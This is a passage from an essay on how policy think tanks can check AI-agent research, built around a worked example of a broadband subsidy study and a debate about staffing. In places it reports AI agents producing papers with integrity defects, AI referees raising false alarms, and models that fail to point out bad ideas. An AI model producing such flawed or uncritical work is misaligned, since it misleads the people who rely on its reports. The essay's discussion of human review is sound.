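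The fellow's list for Calder would include the main outcome, both comparison groups, the years, the threshold of 3 and the rule for concluding that the grant worked. An agent should compare the plan with both the draft and the run logs, because comparing it with the draft alone would not reveal regressions that the draft leaves out. If the plan names two main estimates and the log shows 240 regressions, the report needs to explain what happened to the others.

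Departing from a plan can be reasonable if the report discloses it. In Wallsten's study of research assistants, for example, the sharpest change was in one NBER series on methods, where only 2 of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant. Wallsten discloses in the abstract that he found this after looking through every programme, and that the number is small. An audit can confirm that a report contains this kind of disclosure, but it can't fix a plan that was too vague for the agents to depart from.

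### Agents as hostile referees

Simulated referees have improved faster than any other check. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured how often AI verifiers find a known error in an economics paper. The first reasoning models found around 30 percent. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to find 99 percent. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell to roughly one ninetieth of what it had been a year before.

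The 99 percent figure comes from papers with one error each. Verifiers find a smaller share of the errors when a paper has several, as a real draft usually does. The test also covers only the kinds of error in the researchers' classification. A model's stated confidence is too unreliable for a fellow to use in deciding when to skip human review.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In November 2026 a widely shared post on X claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) found that the detailed checking covered 659 papers. Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the results. The first "error" was a 2015 paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence.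 Durrett concludes that the AI was wrong about many of the listed errors. A few examples can't establish a false-alarm rate, but they show why a think tank shouldn't let agents correct a draft without a person reviewing the changes.

*Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen 2026) describes a more careful design, used in an AI audit of 138 papers by those two economists. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work, recomputing headline numbers and checking whether the cited sources supported the claims. A third agent then tried to refute every alleged problem, discarded those it refuted, and searched for anything both auditors had missed. This left 2,035 problems, 147 of which the agent graded as serious enough to change a headline number. These findings are based on the models' judgments, and the astrophysics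 episode is a good reason not to treat them as established errors. But the procedure is worth copying for Calder, where the refuting agent would save the fellow from reading the weakest objections.

### When two checkers miss the same error

A second checker helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose each one misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of errors (0.10 × 0.10) will get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5 percent will (0.10 × 0.50). In a draft with 40 errors, probably none would get through in the first case and about two in the second. Each checker's own miss rate is 10 percent in both cases, so the fellow can't tell from those rates how much their misses overlap.

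Two runs of one model are especially likely to share mistakes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes two AI runs that reached the same central result in economic theory without access to each other's work. The paper calls this reassuring, but cautions that both runs used Claude Opus 4.8, so any bias in the model would affect both. Switching to another company's model should help, though it may have learned from many of the same textbooks and papers.

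A fellow could measure how much the two checkers' misses overlap by having an agent plant 300 errors in old drafts for both to find. If the first checker misses 30 and the second misses 15 of those 30, the overlap is about half, with a 95 percent range of roughly a third to two thirds. The planted errors need to be hard to find, because a checker that catches 99 percent of them would miss only three, too few to estimate the overlap.

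### Is checked work "completely reliable"?

Furman thinks agents have largely solved fact-checking. "If you have fact-checking agents, what comes out is completely reliable," he told Irwin, and he attributed worries about hallucination to outdated or incompetent use. He was talking about factual reliability in work that is "done properly", not promising that every conclusion would be right.

He has a good case on that narrow reading. An agent with a full provenance record can compare every quotation and number with its source, without getting careless by the three-hundredth. But "completely" is too strong. If each draft starts with 20 errors and a checker finds 99 percent of them, an average of 0.2 errors per report will survive, or five a year across 25 reports. A checker that finds 90 percent would leave 50 a year.

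Finished AI papers have done much worse than that. Project APE's models reviewed one another's work, yet the later check flagged severe errors in 84 percent of the papers. The project generated those papers between January and April 2026, when verifiers were weaker, and some of those errors may be false alarms. More recently, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reported that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

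None of this evidence comes from Paperwright, whose tracing may well work better. But Paperwright's simulated referees left two problems open in the data-centre paper, and neither was a number that didn't match its source. Furman's claim is close to true for quotations and copied numbers, but it doesn't extend to whether the study made the right comparison, which a policymaker also has to rely on.

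### Readers from outside

Torrey could dismiss a supposed error quickly because he already knew the paper. Bishop likewise looked up handedness, one of her own research topics, and found that the NIH study's database had coded one article on it as "handedness right", another as "hand preference" and a third as the name of a questionnaire. Someone without her background might have seen nothing odd in those rows.

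The fellow should choose outside readers for that sort of knowledge. For Calder, a retired licensing official or a rural pharmacist may be more useful than another economist. The fellow should ask them specific questions, such as "What else happened to pharmacies here in 2024?", rather than just sending them ninety pages for comment. Someone in the trade would probably mention the bankrupt chain within five minutes, and an agent could then remove its shops and rerun the estimates almost at once.

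Experience in economic theory offers some support for this division of labour. According to the Economist article that Cowen quotes, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw, but that knowing where to look still depends on a person's judgement. Theory papers are very different from pharmacy grants, but the pharmacist and the agent would split the work in the same way.

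Outside readers miss many errors. In Refine's sample of papers accepted by the best economics journals, one in ten had a serious error. Reviewers seldom run the code or count the regressions, so their approval can't replace the earlier checks. The fellow also learns very little if the only economist who reads the Calder report is a friend who favors rural subsidies.

### The fellow's own reading

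The final draft has passed every other check before the fellow reads it, which makes it hard to read suspiciously. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can come from a sensible habit. After 50 sources in a row have supported their claims, the fellow expects the next one to do the same and skims it. Better agents make this worse, because a fellow who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking.

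*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which 288 researchers, in 103 teams, assessed whether social-science results were reproducible. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal human involvement. The assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams, but no better than the teams without AI. Current models are much stronger, and ChatGPT's weakness may explain why the teams it led did worse. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person with an AI checker must be better than a careful person working alone.

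*AI Framing and Review Behavior*, an experiment registered for January 2026, is designed to separate the reader's attitude from the quality of the work. HR and finance professionals all review the same series of drafts, with the same planted errors, and only the description of the AI assistant changes. If one group catches fewer errors, the description must be the reason. The experiment also measures how confident people feel about signing off.

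A fellow can plant errors too. An agent puts ten into a copy of the draft and keeps the list hidden. Suppose the fellow finds seven of the ten, along with 14 genuine errors. If the fellow is equally good at spotting both kinds, those 14 are about 70 percent of the genuine ones, so there were about 20 and six are still in the draft. The planted errors may be easier to find than the real ones, in which case more than six remain. (The fellow should make the corrections in the original, so that none of the planted errors ends up in front of the committee.)

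The fellow can't read everything with equal care. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that coding agents' mistakes often don't show in the final output, and that important choices of method can be buried in hundreds of lines of logs. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, built a tool that displays the steps of an analysis for a person to inspect. Calder's agents could produce a similar record, a page or two long, that lists every choice that might change the estimate and links to the code for each.

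Mathematics provides an extreme example of how little of a result people may need to check themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with proofs that a computer could check. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, counted 20.6 megabytes of proof and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements for humans to read. The computer could confirm that each proof was valid, but experts still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what was intended. Four weeks later they were still disputing one of the ten. Calder's definition of a closure is about three lines long, and if those lines are wrong, checking the code will not correct the error.

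The fellow should also check that they understand the report before approving it. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár et al., 2026) presents a system that writes an exam from a research paper to test whether its author can critically assess the contents. In a trial, 31 researchers took exams on papers they had written and papers they hadn't. The scores separated the two groups of attempts with an AUC of 0.90, which means that an attempt on someone's own paper would outscore an attempt on someone else's about nine times in ten. An agent could ask the fellow similar questions about the report, such as why the study includes the neighbouring states, or how the estimate would change if every sale of a pharmacy counted as a closure. A fellow who can't answer them isn't ready to publish the report, though good answers wouldn't show that it is right.

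### How many reports one fellow can check

All of this takes time that agents can't supply. Suppose the fellow sets aside 1,000 hours a year for review and spends 40 on each report. That allows 25 reports a year, however many the agents can write. The 40 hours might go like this:

| Review work for one report | Hours |
|---|---|
| Approving the definitions, the plan and the results at the earlier stops | 9 |
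| Checking 100 claims against their sources, at six minutes each | 10 |
| Settling differences between the two models' estimates | 3 |
| Deciding on 32 objections from simulated referees, at 15 minutes each | 8 |
| Consulting outside readers and dealing with their comments | 3 |
| Reading the full draft and the code behind the main result | 7 |

A referee that raises too many objections could use up much of this. If it raised 80 instead of 32, dealing with them would take 20 hours, each report would need 52 hours, and the year's total would fall to 19 reports. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators who use AI to find violations. When people have to review every flag and reviewers are scarce, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection. The fellow might therefore prefer a referee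 that finds slightly fewer errors but is wrong much less often.

Even 25 reports a year is optimistic. A working year has about 1,800 hours. Checking 25 reports takes 1,000 of them, and writing the pages that policymakers read takes another 400, at two days per report. That leaves 400 hours, about nine a week, for choosing topics, writing commissions, meeting officials and raising money. A fellow who needs 15 hours a week for that work can manage about 20 reports. Checking 50 reports in the same 1,000 hours would allow 20 hours for each, which covers the first two rows of the table and leaves one hour for the other four.

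## A worked example: a broadband subsidy study made in two weeks

Wallsten spent two weeks on his broadband study, *Already Being Built*, which gives a real figure to compare with that estimate. At that pace, someone who did nothing else could finish roughly 25 studies a year. Wallsten puts the cost of the AI at a few hundred dollars. He says the study would once have taken a year, but that is a rough estimate from memory, since he mentions one research assistant in his first account and several in another ten days later. Even if it would have taken only six months, the work went about thirteen times faster.

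### Who did what

The study is about how much of the new broadband in subsidised areas the subsidies caused, and how much companies would have built anyway. Wallsten had long asked this question. Technology Policy Institute's *Wallsten on How to Evaluate Broadband Stimulus Dollars* (2009) describes his argument that a new $7 billion federal plan would waste money if it paid for projects that providers were already undertaking. He wanted the government to build evaluation into the grants. Rosston and Wallsten (2013) wrote in *The Broadband Stimulus* that scores of economists had debunked the rationale for rural subsidies. He therefore came to the 2026 study knowing a great deal about the subject and with a view about how the study would probably turn out.

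Wallsten set the design and reviewed the results, and left most of the other work to the agents. Claude assembled data for 2015 to 2025 from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Census Bureau, two state grant programmes and a private company's internet speed tests. The agents also did some of the design work by proposing statistical models, according to Wallsten's later account, but he decided which places to compare.

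Agents could not have done this a year earlier. *From Simple to Impossible* (Lovin and Wallsten, 2025) tested six agents on small jobs using the FCC's broadband map, one of the sources for the later study. Given exact instructions, the agents downloaded a single file of Iowa fibre data in 52 percent of attempts. None fully succeeded at downloading every year of the data or at counting how many Iowa locations gained fibre each year. Many downloaded the same file repeatedly, apparently without detecting that they already had it.

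Better models explain only part of the change. The agents in the 2025 test looked at screenshots and clicked through a website, with a limit of fifty steps, and none tried to write a script to process the data. In 2026, Claude wrote code from the start. Wallsten's knowledge of the data carried over between the two. He had picked the FCC data for the test partly because he had worked with them extensively, and a person needs that experience to spot a strange number in an agent's table.

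The finished report has "A note on methods and the use of AI" on page 7, between the executive summary and the first chapter. That is a good place for it, because a policymaker who reads the summary has to turn just one more page to find it. The title page names Wallsten alone and doesn't mention AI. A month later, the title page of his next study said that Claude had carried out the work under his direction.

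### Why the effect is 17 points and not 19

Of the six programmes, the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF) awarded the most money at auction. It used a reverse auction, in which companies compete to serve an area for the smallest subsidy. The auction ended in November 2020 and awarded $9.2 billion to 180 bidders, with payments spread over ten years, according to *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund* by USAC, the body that pays out the money.

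Many of those awards later fell through. The Benton Institute's *A Troubled Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Program Comes Due* describes big winners that failed a stricter FCC review, followed by a trickle of defaults. This left areas where a company had won a subsidy but never received it, and Wallsten used those areas as the comparison group.

His main measure is whether broadband of at least 100 megabits per second down and 20 up is available at a location from a wired or licensed wireless provider. A location is a building, so a block of flats counts once. Of every 100 subsidised locations, 21 already had this service available in June 2022, when the location data begin. Another 49 gained it by December 2025, and 30 still had no qualifying service available.

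In the comparison areas, the share with service rose by 30 points over the same period. Subtracting 30 from 49 gives 19, but the programme's effect in the headline table is 17. The figures differ because Wallsten compared areas within matched groups and then weighted each group by the number of subsidised locations in it.

A made-up example with two groups shows how that works. The totals are the real ones, but everything else in the table is invented.

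| Group | Share of subsidised locations | Share of comparison locations | Gain in subsidised areas | Gain in comparison areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a town | 60% | 50% | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| Remote | 40% | 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 49 | 30 | 17 |

The difference in the bottom row is 17 points (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20). Simple subtraction gives 19 because the comparison group has a larger share of remote locations, where companies build slowly, than the subsidised group. With the same mix as the subsidised group, the comparison group would have gained 32 points (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20), and 49 minus 32 is 17.

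So of the 49 locations that gained service, about 32 would have gained it by the end of 2025 without the subsidy and 17 would not. This is what Wallsten means by saying that the programmes "mostly paid for service that was coming anyway".

He then converts the effect into time saved. Subsidised areas reached each level of coverage earlier than they would have without the subsidy. They reached 35 percent coverage about 0.6 years sooner, for example, and 53 percent about 1.3 years sooner. Averaging these gaps over every subsidised location, including those that gained nothing, gives 0.32 years, or just under four months.

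A reader can check that figure roughly without the full data. The subsidised areas' lead grew from zero in June 2022 to 17 points in December 2025. If it grew steadily, the lead averaged 8.5 points over 3.5 years, and 0.085 × 3.5 is 0.30 years per location. The lead presumably grew a little faster at the start, which would explain why the study's figure is slightly higher.

The public had paid $610 per subsidised location by the end of 2025. Dividing that by 0.32 years gives about $1,900, the cost of bringing service to one location a year earlier, or about $160 a month. The same division gives the table's figures for the other programmes, within rounding. In Wisconsin, $2,780 divided by 0.97 years is close to the $2,850 in the table.

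### What 561 matching numbers prove

Codex's own code reproduced all but two of the 563 numbers in the report's tables. Wallsten reports that those two were rounding errors from converting coefficients to percentages, so the check was sensitive enough to catch a very small mistake.

The 563 tests include repeats, since an estimate that appears in both the executive summary and a chapter counts twice. That matters little when nearly everything matched, but a think tank that advertised such a figure should count each estimate once.

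A bigger limitation is that Codex started from data the project had already assembled. Wallsten says Codex checked "substantial parts" of how Claude had built the data against the written methods, so it left other parts unchecked. Suppose the assembled table had labelled some RDOF locations as unsubsidised, and these made up a tenth of the comparison group. The group's measured gain would be 33.7 points (0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 49) instead of 32, and the estimated effect would shrink from 17 points to about 15. Codex would also get about 15, because it would use the same table.

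There are many chances for that kind of slip when joining ten years of broadband maps to six sets of subsidy records, and an agent may not catch one by running its own code. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave two models 40 programming tasks. Success rose from 79 percent when the model only wrote a script to 97 percent when it could also run and revise the script. Running and revising removed most outright failures but "only some wrong estimates", presumably because a crash alerts the agent to an error and using the wrong column doesn't.

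Wallsten's next study, on whether AI is replacing research assistants, had a better check on its results. Wallsten reports that a parallel study in a different AI system also coded every paper, so the two systems didn't share a coded dataset, and it found the same pattern. Reading acknowledgments is much simpler than assembling broadband records, so building the broadband dataset a second time would have taken more work. Still, the whole broadband study cost a few hundred dollars, and paying for the data twice would be a small expense for a report about billions in public spending.

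He also froze the protocol for that study on October 15, eight days after publishing his account of the broadband work and before any papers were coded. By November 4 it had 40 amendments, about two a day. But each has a date and a note of what was already known from the study, so a critic can tell which changes were made without knowing the results.

### The judgements behind the conclusion

Even if every number in the broadband tables is right, the conclusion still depends on choices Wallsten made, most importantly which places to compare. This table lists the four federal programmes in the order he ranks them, from the most credible comparison to the least, followed by the two state programmes.

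| Programme | Compared with | Gain in subsidised areas | Gain in comparison areas | Effect | Cost of one location-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDOF | Winners the FCC rejected or that withdrew | 49 | 30 | 17 | $1,900 |
| CAF II | Areas with bids but no award | 35 | 24 | 10 | At least $2,080 |
| Enhanced A-CAM | Carriers that declined the offer | 8 | 7 | None detected | None given |
| Capital Projects Fund | Equally unserved blocks in the same counties | 55 | 51 | 3.5 | $7,100 to $11,600 |
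| Wisconsin | Applications ranked below the cutoff | 81 | 39 | 43 | $2,850 |
| New York | Blocks awarded to satellite | Not comparable | Not comparable | 4 | $18,000 |

The RDOF comparison is good because some company thought each area worth bidding for, but companies don't withdraw at random. The Benton Institute mentions providers that wanted to get out as costs rose. If they gave up the places that were hardest to build in, the comparison areas would have gained service slowly anyway, and the 17-point estimate would be too high. The estimate would be too low if they gave up places where a rival was already laying fibre, since those areas would have gained service unusually fast. Matching areas on their features helps only with differences recorded in the data.

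Other public money may also explain part of the comparison areas' gain. The Capital Projects Fund started in 2022, while RDOF was under way, and states had their own grants. If some of that money reached places where an RDOF winner had dropped out, the service counted as "coming anyway" would include some that taxpayers bought through a different programme. This is the first thing to check before using the result to argue that rural areas need no subsidy.

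New York's results depend heavily on the choice of outcome. The state's programme had a 4-point effect on 100/20 access, at a cost of $18,000 per location-year. But New York had set out to build fibre, and on fibre the subsidised areas were still 32 points ahead in 2025, at about $1,100 per location-year, roughly a sixteenth of the cost. Wallsten gives the $18,000 figure in the main table and the $1,100 figure in a note below it.

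For the Capital Projects Fund, the number of buildings served is also uncertain. The FCC's map shows about 60 percent as many as the Treasury estimates, which raises the cost of a location-year from $7,100 to $11,600. Both figures assume that companies finish every funded location by the December 2026 deadline, and both depend on how fast the subsidised areas' lead fades after that. Wallsten notes that the assumption about fading matters more than sampling error.

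RDOF's figure of $1,900 requires no such forecast only because it stops at the end of 2025. Payments will continue until they reach $1,740 per location, and the subsidised areas still have a 17-point lead. If that lead shrinks steadily to nothing over two years, it would add 0.17 years to the 0.32 counted through 2025, and a location-year would cost about $3,550. If the lead instead holds for five years and then disappears, it would add 0.85 years, and the cost would be about $1,490. Both scenarios are simple illustrations, but they put the final cost anywhere from a fifth below the published figure to almost double it.

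Enhanced A-CAM is at an even earlier stage. It offers carriers $1 billion a year for fifteen years, and the data cover only the first two and a half. Wallsten can't distinguish its effect from zero by 2025, which is a reasonable finding about those years but a poor basis for saying the programme will never achieve anything.

The word "mostly" in the headline is also a problem. It fairly describes RDOF, where about two thirds of the gain would have happened anyway, but not Wisconsin, where the grants caused 43 of the 81 points, just over half. In his blog post, Wallsten says the programmes with credible comparisons bought "a year or so" of earlier service. Wisconsin's average was 0.97 years, but RDOF's was 0.32 and CAF II's was 0.56. For RDOF, the phrase is closer to the longest gaps in the chart than to the average. Replicating the regressions would not catch either problem, because both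 phrases are summaries in words.

A sceptic of rural subsidies made all these choices, and the results mostly support his view, though that doesn't make them wrong. He reports Wisconsin's much better result in the same table, ranks his own comparisons by credibility, and lists the assumptions behind the weaker ones. A fellow with a long record on a subject could go further and ask someone known for the opposite view to choose the comparison group, then have agents run both versions of the study.

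### Another study of the same fund

On November 17, six weeks after Wallsten's report, the Phoenix Center, another American think tank, published its own RDOF study. *Phoenix Center Study Says Rural Digital Fund Subsidies Weren't Necessary* (Keith, 2026) reports that roughly 70 percent of the subsidies the study examined went to broadband that companies would have built anyway. Wallsten's figures imply about 65 percent (32 of 49). If the two percentages measured the same thing, the Phoenix Center's figure would imply an effect of about 15 points rather than 17.

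They may not measure quite the same thing, since Keith describes a share of the subsidies and the 65 percent is a share of the locations that gained service. The agreement is still more informative than the match between Claude and Codex if the Phoenix Center chose its comparison areas independently. If it also used areas where RDOF winners had dropped out, both studies would have the same weakness. The Phoenix Center could also have read Wallsten's report first, which would make the agreement less informative.

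Neither result quite supports the headline that the subsidies "weren't necessary". Wallsten estimates that 17 of every 100 subsidised locations had service at the end of 2025 because of the programme, so it was arguably necessary for those locations. Keith's subheading, that RDOF sped up deployment, is closer to what Wallsten found.

A search in early December found no published criticism of Wallsten's report, and so no replies from him. Two months is a short time to critique a study of this length, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that it is right. Some of its readers have money at stake. The FCC is considering how to reform its support for high-cost rural areas, and ITIF, another Washington think tank, urges the agency in *Comments to FCC Regarding Reforming the High-Cost Program For an All-IP Future* to let A-CAM support expire.

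Carriers that want to keep such payments have good reason to attack the Enhanced A-CAM result. They would probably start with the comparison group, because a carrier that turned down the offer may have already built most of its network. Its customers would have had little left to gain, or the carrier may have been able to finish the network with its own money. Wallsten would have to say which was more common. He can't use Codex's replication to do so, because Codex took the comparison group as given.

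## Work that still needs people

If the carriers attack his broadband study, Wallsten will have to defend his comparison group himself, probably to regulators who can ask follow-up questions. In October and November 2026, economists argued publicly about how much of a policy organisation's work needs a person in this way. Furman started the argument with a remark about the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

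### Ten people or thirty-five

On the day Econvitals opened, Furman told Irwin that if he still ran the council and had to choose between today's AI and 20 staff members who had doctorates or were working toward them, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". People would still have to attend meetings and talk to Congress and the press, but he called that a fraction of the council's work.

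Many of Furman's friends and former colleagues disliked this. On November 1 he replied that he was mad at himself for choosing an example that had closed off the conversation. But he now thought about ten people with AI could do most of what 35 had done, so his figure of 20 may have been too low.

Furman's reasons depend on the tasks in each job and have little to do with rank. The 5 percent of his own junior job that he thinks AI couldn't do was mostly helping Joseph Stiglitz on trips, such as once finding him a new tie after a spill. Some economists with decades of experience also spend most of their time on analysis, so Furman considers them exposed too. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, which manages the White House policy process, are probably safer because they run meetings and build coalitions.

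Furman's estimate covers only the work the council did when he ran it, from 2013 to early 2017. He sees a separate and more important question in what the council should do in future and with how many people, and most of the replies were about that.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, came closest to disputing the estimate itself. In a post that Irwin quotes, he wrote that busy officials want more than a market analyst's view of the new jobs figures. They also want to know how the figures fit the administration's agenda and the President's trip to Iowa that day, and for this "the human skill of reading-the-room is paramount".

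An agent with the President's diary could write the paragraph about Iowa, but someone who was at Tuesday's meeting would have to tell it that the President lost patience with the same argument there. Furman and Bernstein seem to disagree mainly about how far the writing can be separated from the meetings. If a memo's author needs to have been at the meeting, ten people can cover far fewer meetings than 35 people can.

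Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term, expects the opposite effect on jobs. He built AI tools at two federal offices and found that once research became better and quicker, demand for it grew and the offices needed more economists. This is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount people use.

Using Furman's numbers, if ten people can do what 35 did, the council would need three and a half times as much work to keep 35 people busy. That could happen in government, where a quick answer often leads to another question. But a think tank on a fixed grant couldn't hire more people, however many questions came in.

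Mulligan's evidence also comes from just two offices, described by the person who built their tools. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, but a change in a profession as small as policy research could easily be invisible in national figures.

### Who says no

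Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked for Furman at the council, began by pointing out that his staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab, run economic policy at the Treasury and lead a Fed institute. "That's what '20 staff' become," she wrote. The council hires people who would probably have done well anyway, so working there doesn't explain all of their success. But Furman also credits his own junior job, and the mentoring he got there, with making him who he is.

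Sahm then made a fuller case in a Bloomberg Opinion column, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). She argues that the council's most important job is stopping bad ideas. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, often said the most valuable thing he ever did was a memo he wrote on the council's staff in the 1960s. It opposed a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs.

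In Sahm's experience, staff economists are more likely to say no than the council's political appointees. Many of the economists are on leave from a university or on loan from another agency, so they lose less by objecting. Junior staff also help because they haven't yet absorbed all of the profession's assumptions, and a puzzled look from one of them can make a team rethink a project.

Sahm says that AI models often don't point out bad ideas, even though they have no careers to put at risk by objecting. A user can instruct them to object, but Balani and Panda found that a model told to be harsh may object to sound work too. A colleague's objection is informative partly because the colleague doesn't object to everything. A fellow who works only with agents loses that signal, and would need people outside the organisation who are willing to say that a study is a bad idea.

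Sahm's other example is less convincing as evidence of what AI can't do. A magazine writer had said he was among the nearly half of Americans who couldn't cover a $400 emergency expense without borrowing or selling something. The President wanted to know how this could still be true seven years into a recovery. The team searched every dataset it could find and wrote several memos. Sahm says AI would have made the data work faster but wouldn't have produced a better answer, because nobody had one.

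But AI can answer questions that nobody has answered before. In the lecture *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) points to AI's proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids move. The $400 problem is different because, unlike a mathematical proof, it depends partly on what people meant when they answered a survey. The more durable part of Sahm's story may be that she kept thinking about the question, and a few years later was running the Fed survey it came from.

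### Can a think tank exist without people?

Erica Schoder, executive director of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, put this question to a conference of think-tank staff in Rabat in May. Schoder (2026) answered no, for a reason that would hold even if AI did research well.

She distinguishes knowledge that already exists, in documents, data and the judgement of experienced people, from knowledge that emerges when people with something at stake work through a disagreement. AI is remarkably good at working with knowledge that has been recorded. Her example of the second kind is the Civic Right, a coalition of American conservatives defending democratic norms within their own movement. R Street held about two dozen meetings for it over two years. She says the meetings produced a shared position that no member could have held alone. AI could not have found this position beforehand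 because the members hadn't yet worked it out.

Schoder also thinks the two kinds of knowledge are connected. People develop judgement in such encounters and lose it when the encounters stop. A think tank that replaces these encounters with more papers will look healthier for a while, because papers are easy to count.

Some of this work would need people however good AI became. Suppose a rural legislator in Calder would accept a smaller pharmacy grant if the state also relaxed a staffing rule. She may not realise this until the health department makes the offer. A model might predict the deal in advance, and a better model would do so more often, but neither side is committed until both agree.

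That shows the parties to the deal have to be people, but the think tank isn't one of them. It may only have booked the room and circulated the figures. To conclude that a think tank needs people, Schoder also has to assume that legislators won't speak frankly or make concessions when an agent runs the discussion. This assumption about what people will accept is plausible today, but it could stop being true, and it could already be false for other groups, such as pharmacists.

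Her other main premises are of this kind too. She says that a sound report written overnight by AI would go nowhere "because nobody was taken along", which is a prediction about its readers. She also says that "AI cannot stake its name on what information means". A company could give its system a name, so the difficulty is that few people would care what happened to that name. Her claim that judgement fades without practice is also about people. She offers no measurements, but if she is right, it matters especially to an organisation that relies on one person's judgement.

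Schoder's evidence is mostly her own experience. In fourteen years, she can't remember a brief that changed a legislator's mind by itself, but she can remember briefs that raised questions and started conversations that led to a change. She was presumably there for many of those conversations, but she wouldn't have seen a legislator read a brief alone and change a vote.

### Judging what matters

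Goldsmith-Pinkham divides knowledge work into production (making the output), verification (checking whether it is correct) and judgement (deciding whether it is what anyone wanted). The earlier checks on the Calder study deal with verification. A correct report can still fail on judgement, for example by answering a question about closures when the legislature mostly cares how far people have to drive for insulin.

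Agents can do much of the preparation. They can list who gains and who loses from the grant, find out what other states pay to keep a rural pharmacy or clinic open, and show how the recommendation changes with the value placed on preventing a closure. They can also write the best case for a high value and for a low one. But a person still has to choose the value, and most readers would want to know who did.

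This takes little time for one study, perhaps ten hours including the commission, but when studies are cheap there are more of them, and so more of these decisions. In *Agentic AI, Science, and the Production of Scientists* (2026), the economist David Hummels writes that agents have increased his output but have also taken far more of his time and attention. He wakes too early, keeps going back to prompt Claude on several projects, and says he is having a lot of fun. A fellow with a funder and a legislative deadline often can't set aside a project that goes nowhere, as Hummels can.

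### Learning what nobody has written down

Suppose the fellow drives out to see a pharmacist in one of Calder's eligible towns. She says she had planned to retire in 2025, but the grant made it worth staying until the payments run out. The licence register lists her pharmacy as open, so the study counts a prevented closure, but the grant has only postponed it. If several other pharmacists say the same, the fellow should warn the committee in the report that these pharmacies may all close around the same time in 2027.

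An official might also mention in confidence that the department stopped enforcing a staffing rule in small towns in 2024. That would be another reason for pharmacies there to stay open, and no public record would show it.

Agents could do part of this work, some of it on a scale no fellow could match. An agent could phone every eligible pharmacy, ask the same ten questions and have the answers in a table by evening. For a factual question such as "When does your lease end?", these calls may be better than ten visits. A visit is more useful when the fellow doesn't yet know what to ask. The pharmacist might mention retirement only because the fellow asked about a "for sale" sign in the window.

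Confidential conversations are harder to delegate. An official talks to the fellow because she trusts the fellow to protect her, and knows that the fellow would lose every other source by exposing her. If an agent took the call, she would reasonably wonder who could read the transcript. Some people might be franker with a machine about something embarrassing, but that doesn't mean an official will risk her job by talking to one.

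The fellow can't put the secret in the provenance record, no matter who hears it, but it can still serve as a lead. An agent could compare the department's inspection counts before and after 2024. If inspections in small towns had stopped, the report could cite the counts without mentioning the official.

Ten visits at three hours each, including the drive, would take 30 hours. That is three-quarters of the 40 hours set aside for reviewing the whole report, and the earlier estimate of 20 reports a year included no specific allowance for the visits.

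### Persuading people and bringing them together

As research gets cheaper, persuading people in person may become more important. Wallsten asked Furman in a November interview how anyone in Congress or the agencies would decide which studies to believe if every side could produce a competent-looking one overnight. Calder's pharmacy association could commission a response to the fellow's report on the morning the report appeared. A committee member with two ninety-page reports and no time to compare them will probably ask someone she knows which one to believe.

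Schoder describes a policymaker who tells an agent to find the strongest case for a position, draft a coalition letter and identify partners. She gets what she requested, without the conversation that might have changed her request. This is a fair description of a one-line prompt, but policymakers can also ask an agent to attack their position, and some of them will do so.

The fellow's agents can find who has spoken against the grant, write a one-page brief for each member, arrange the dates and send out notes afterwards. They could also play a hostile legislator the night before the hearing. The fellow still has to be there when a meeting goes wrong, and has to testify, because the committee can invite only someone who can answer its questions.

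For an ordinary report, this might mean 20 hours of briefings plus one roundtable. Building a coalition takes much longer. If R Street's two dozen meetings each took 15 hours to prepare, host and follow up, the total would be 360 hours over two years, or a tenth of one person's working time. One fellow could do that for one or perhaps two subjects, but not for every report.

### Training the next researchers

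Wallsten writes, "I'm helping destroy the ladder I once climbed." He learned empirical research by struggling with raw data and having more experienced economists explain his mistakes, and he later hired assistants who learned the same way. He had no assistants on the broadband study, so no one got that training. Wallsten thinks researchers are still worth investing in, because a subscription buys access to the models but not the years of experience needed to direct them.

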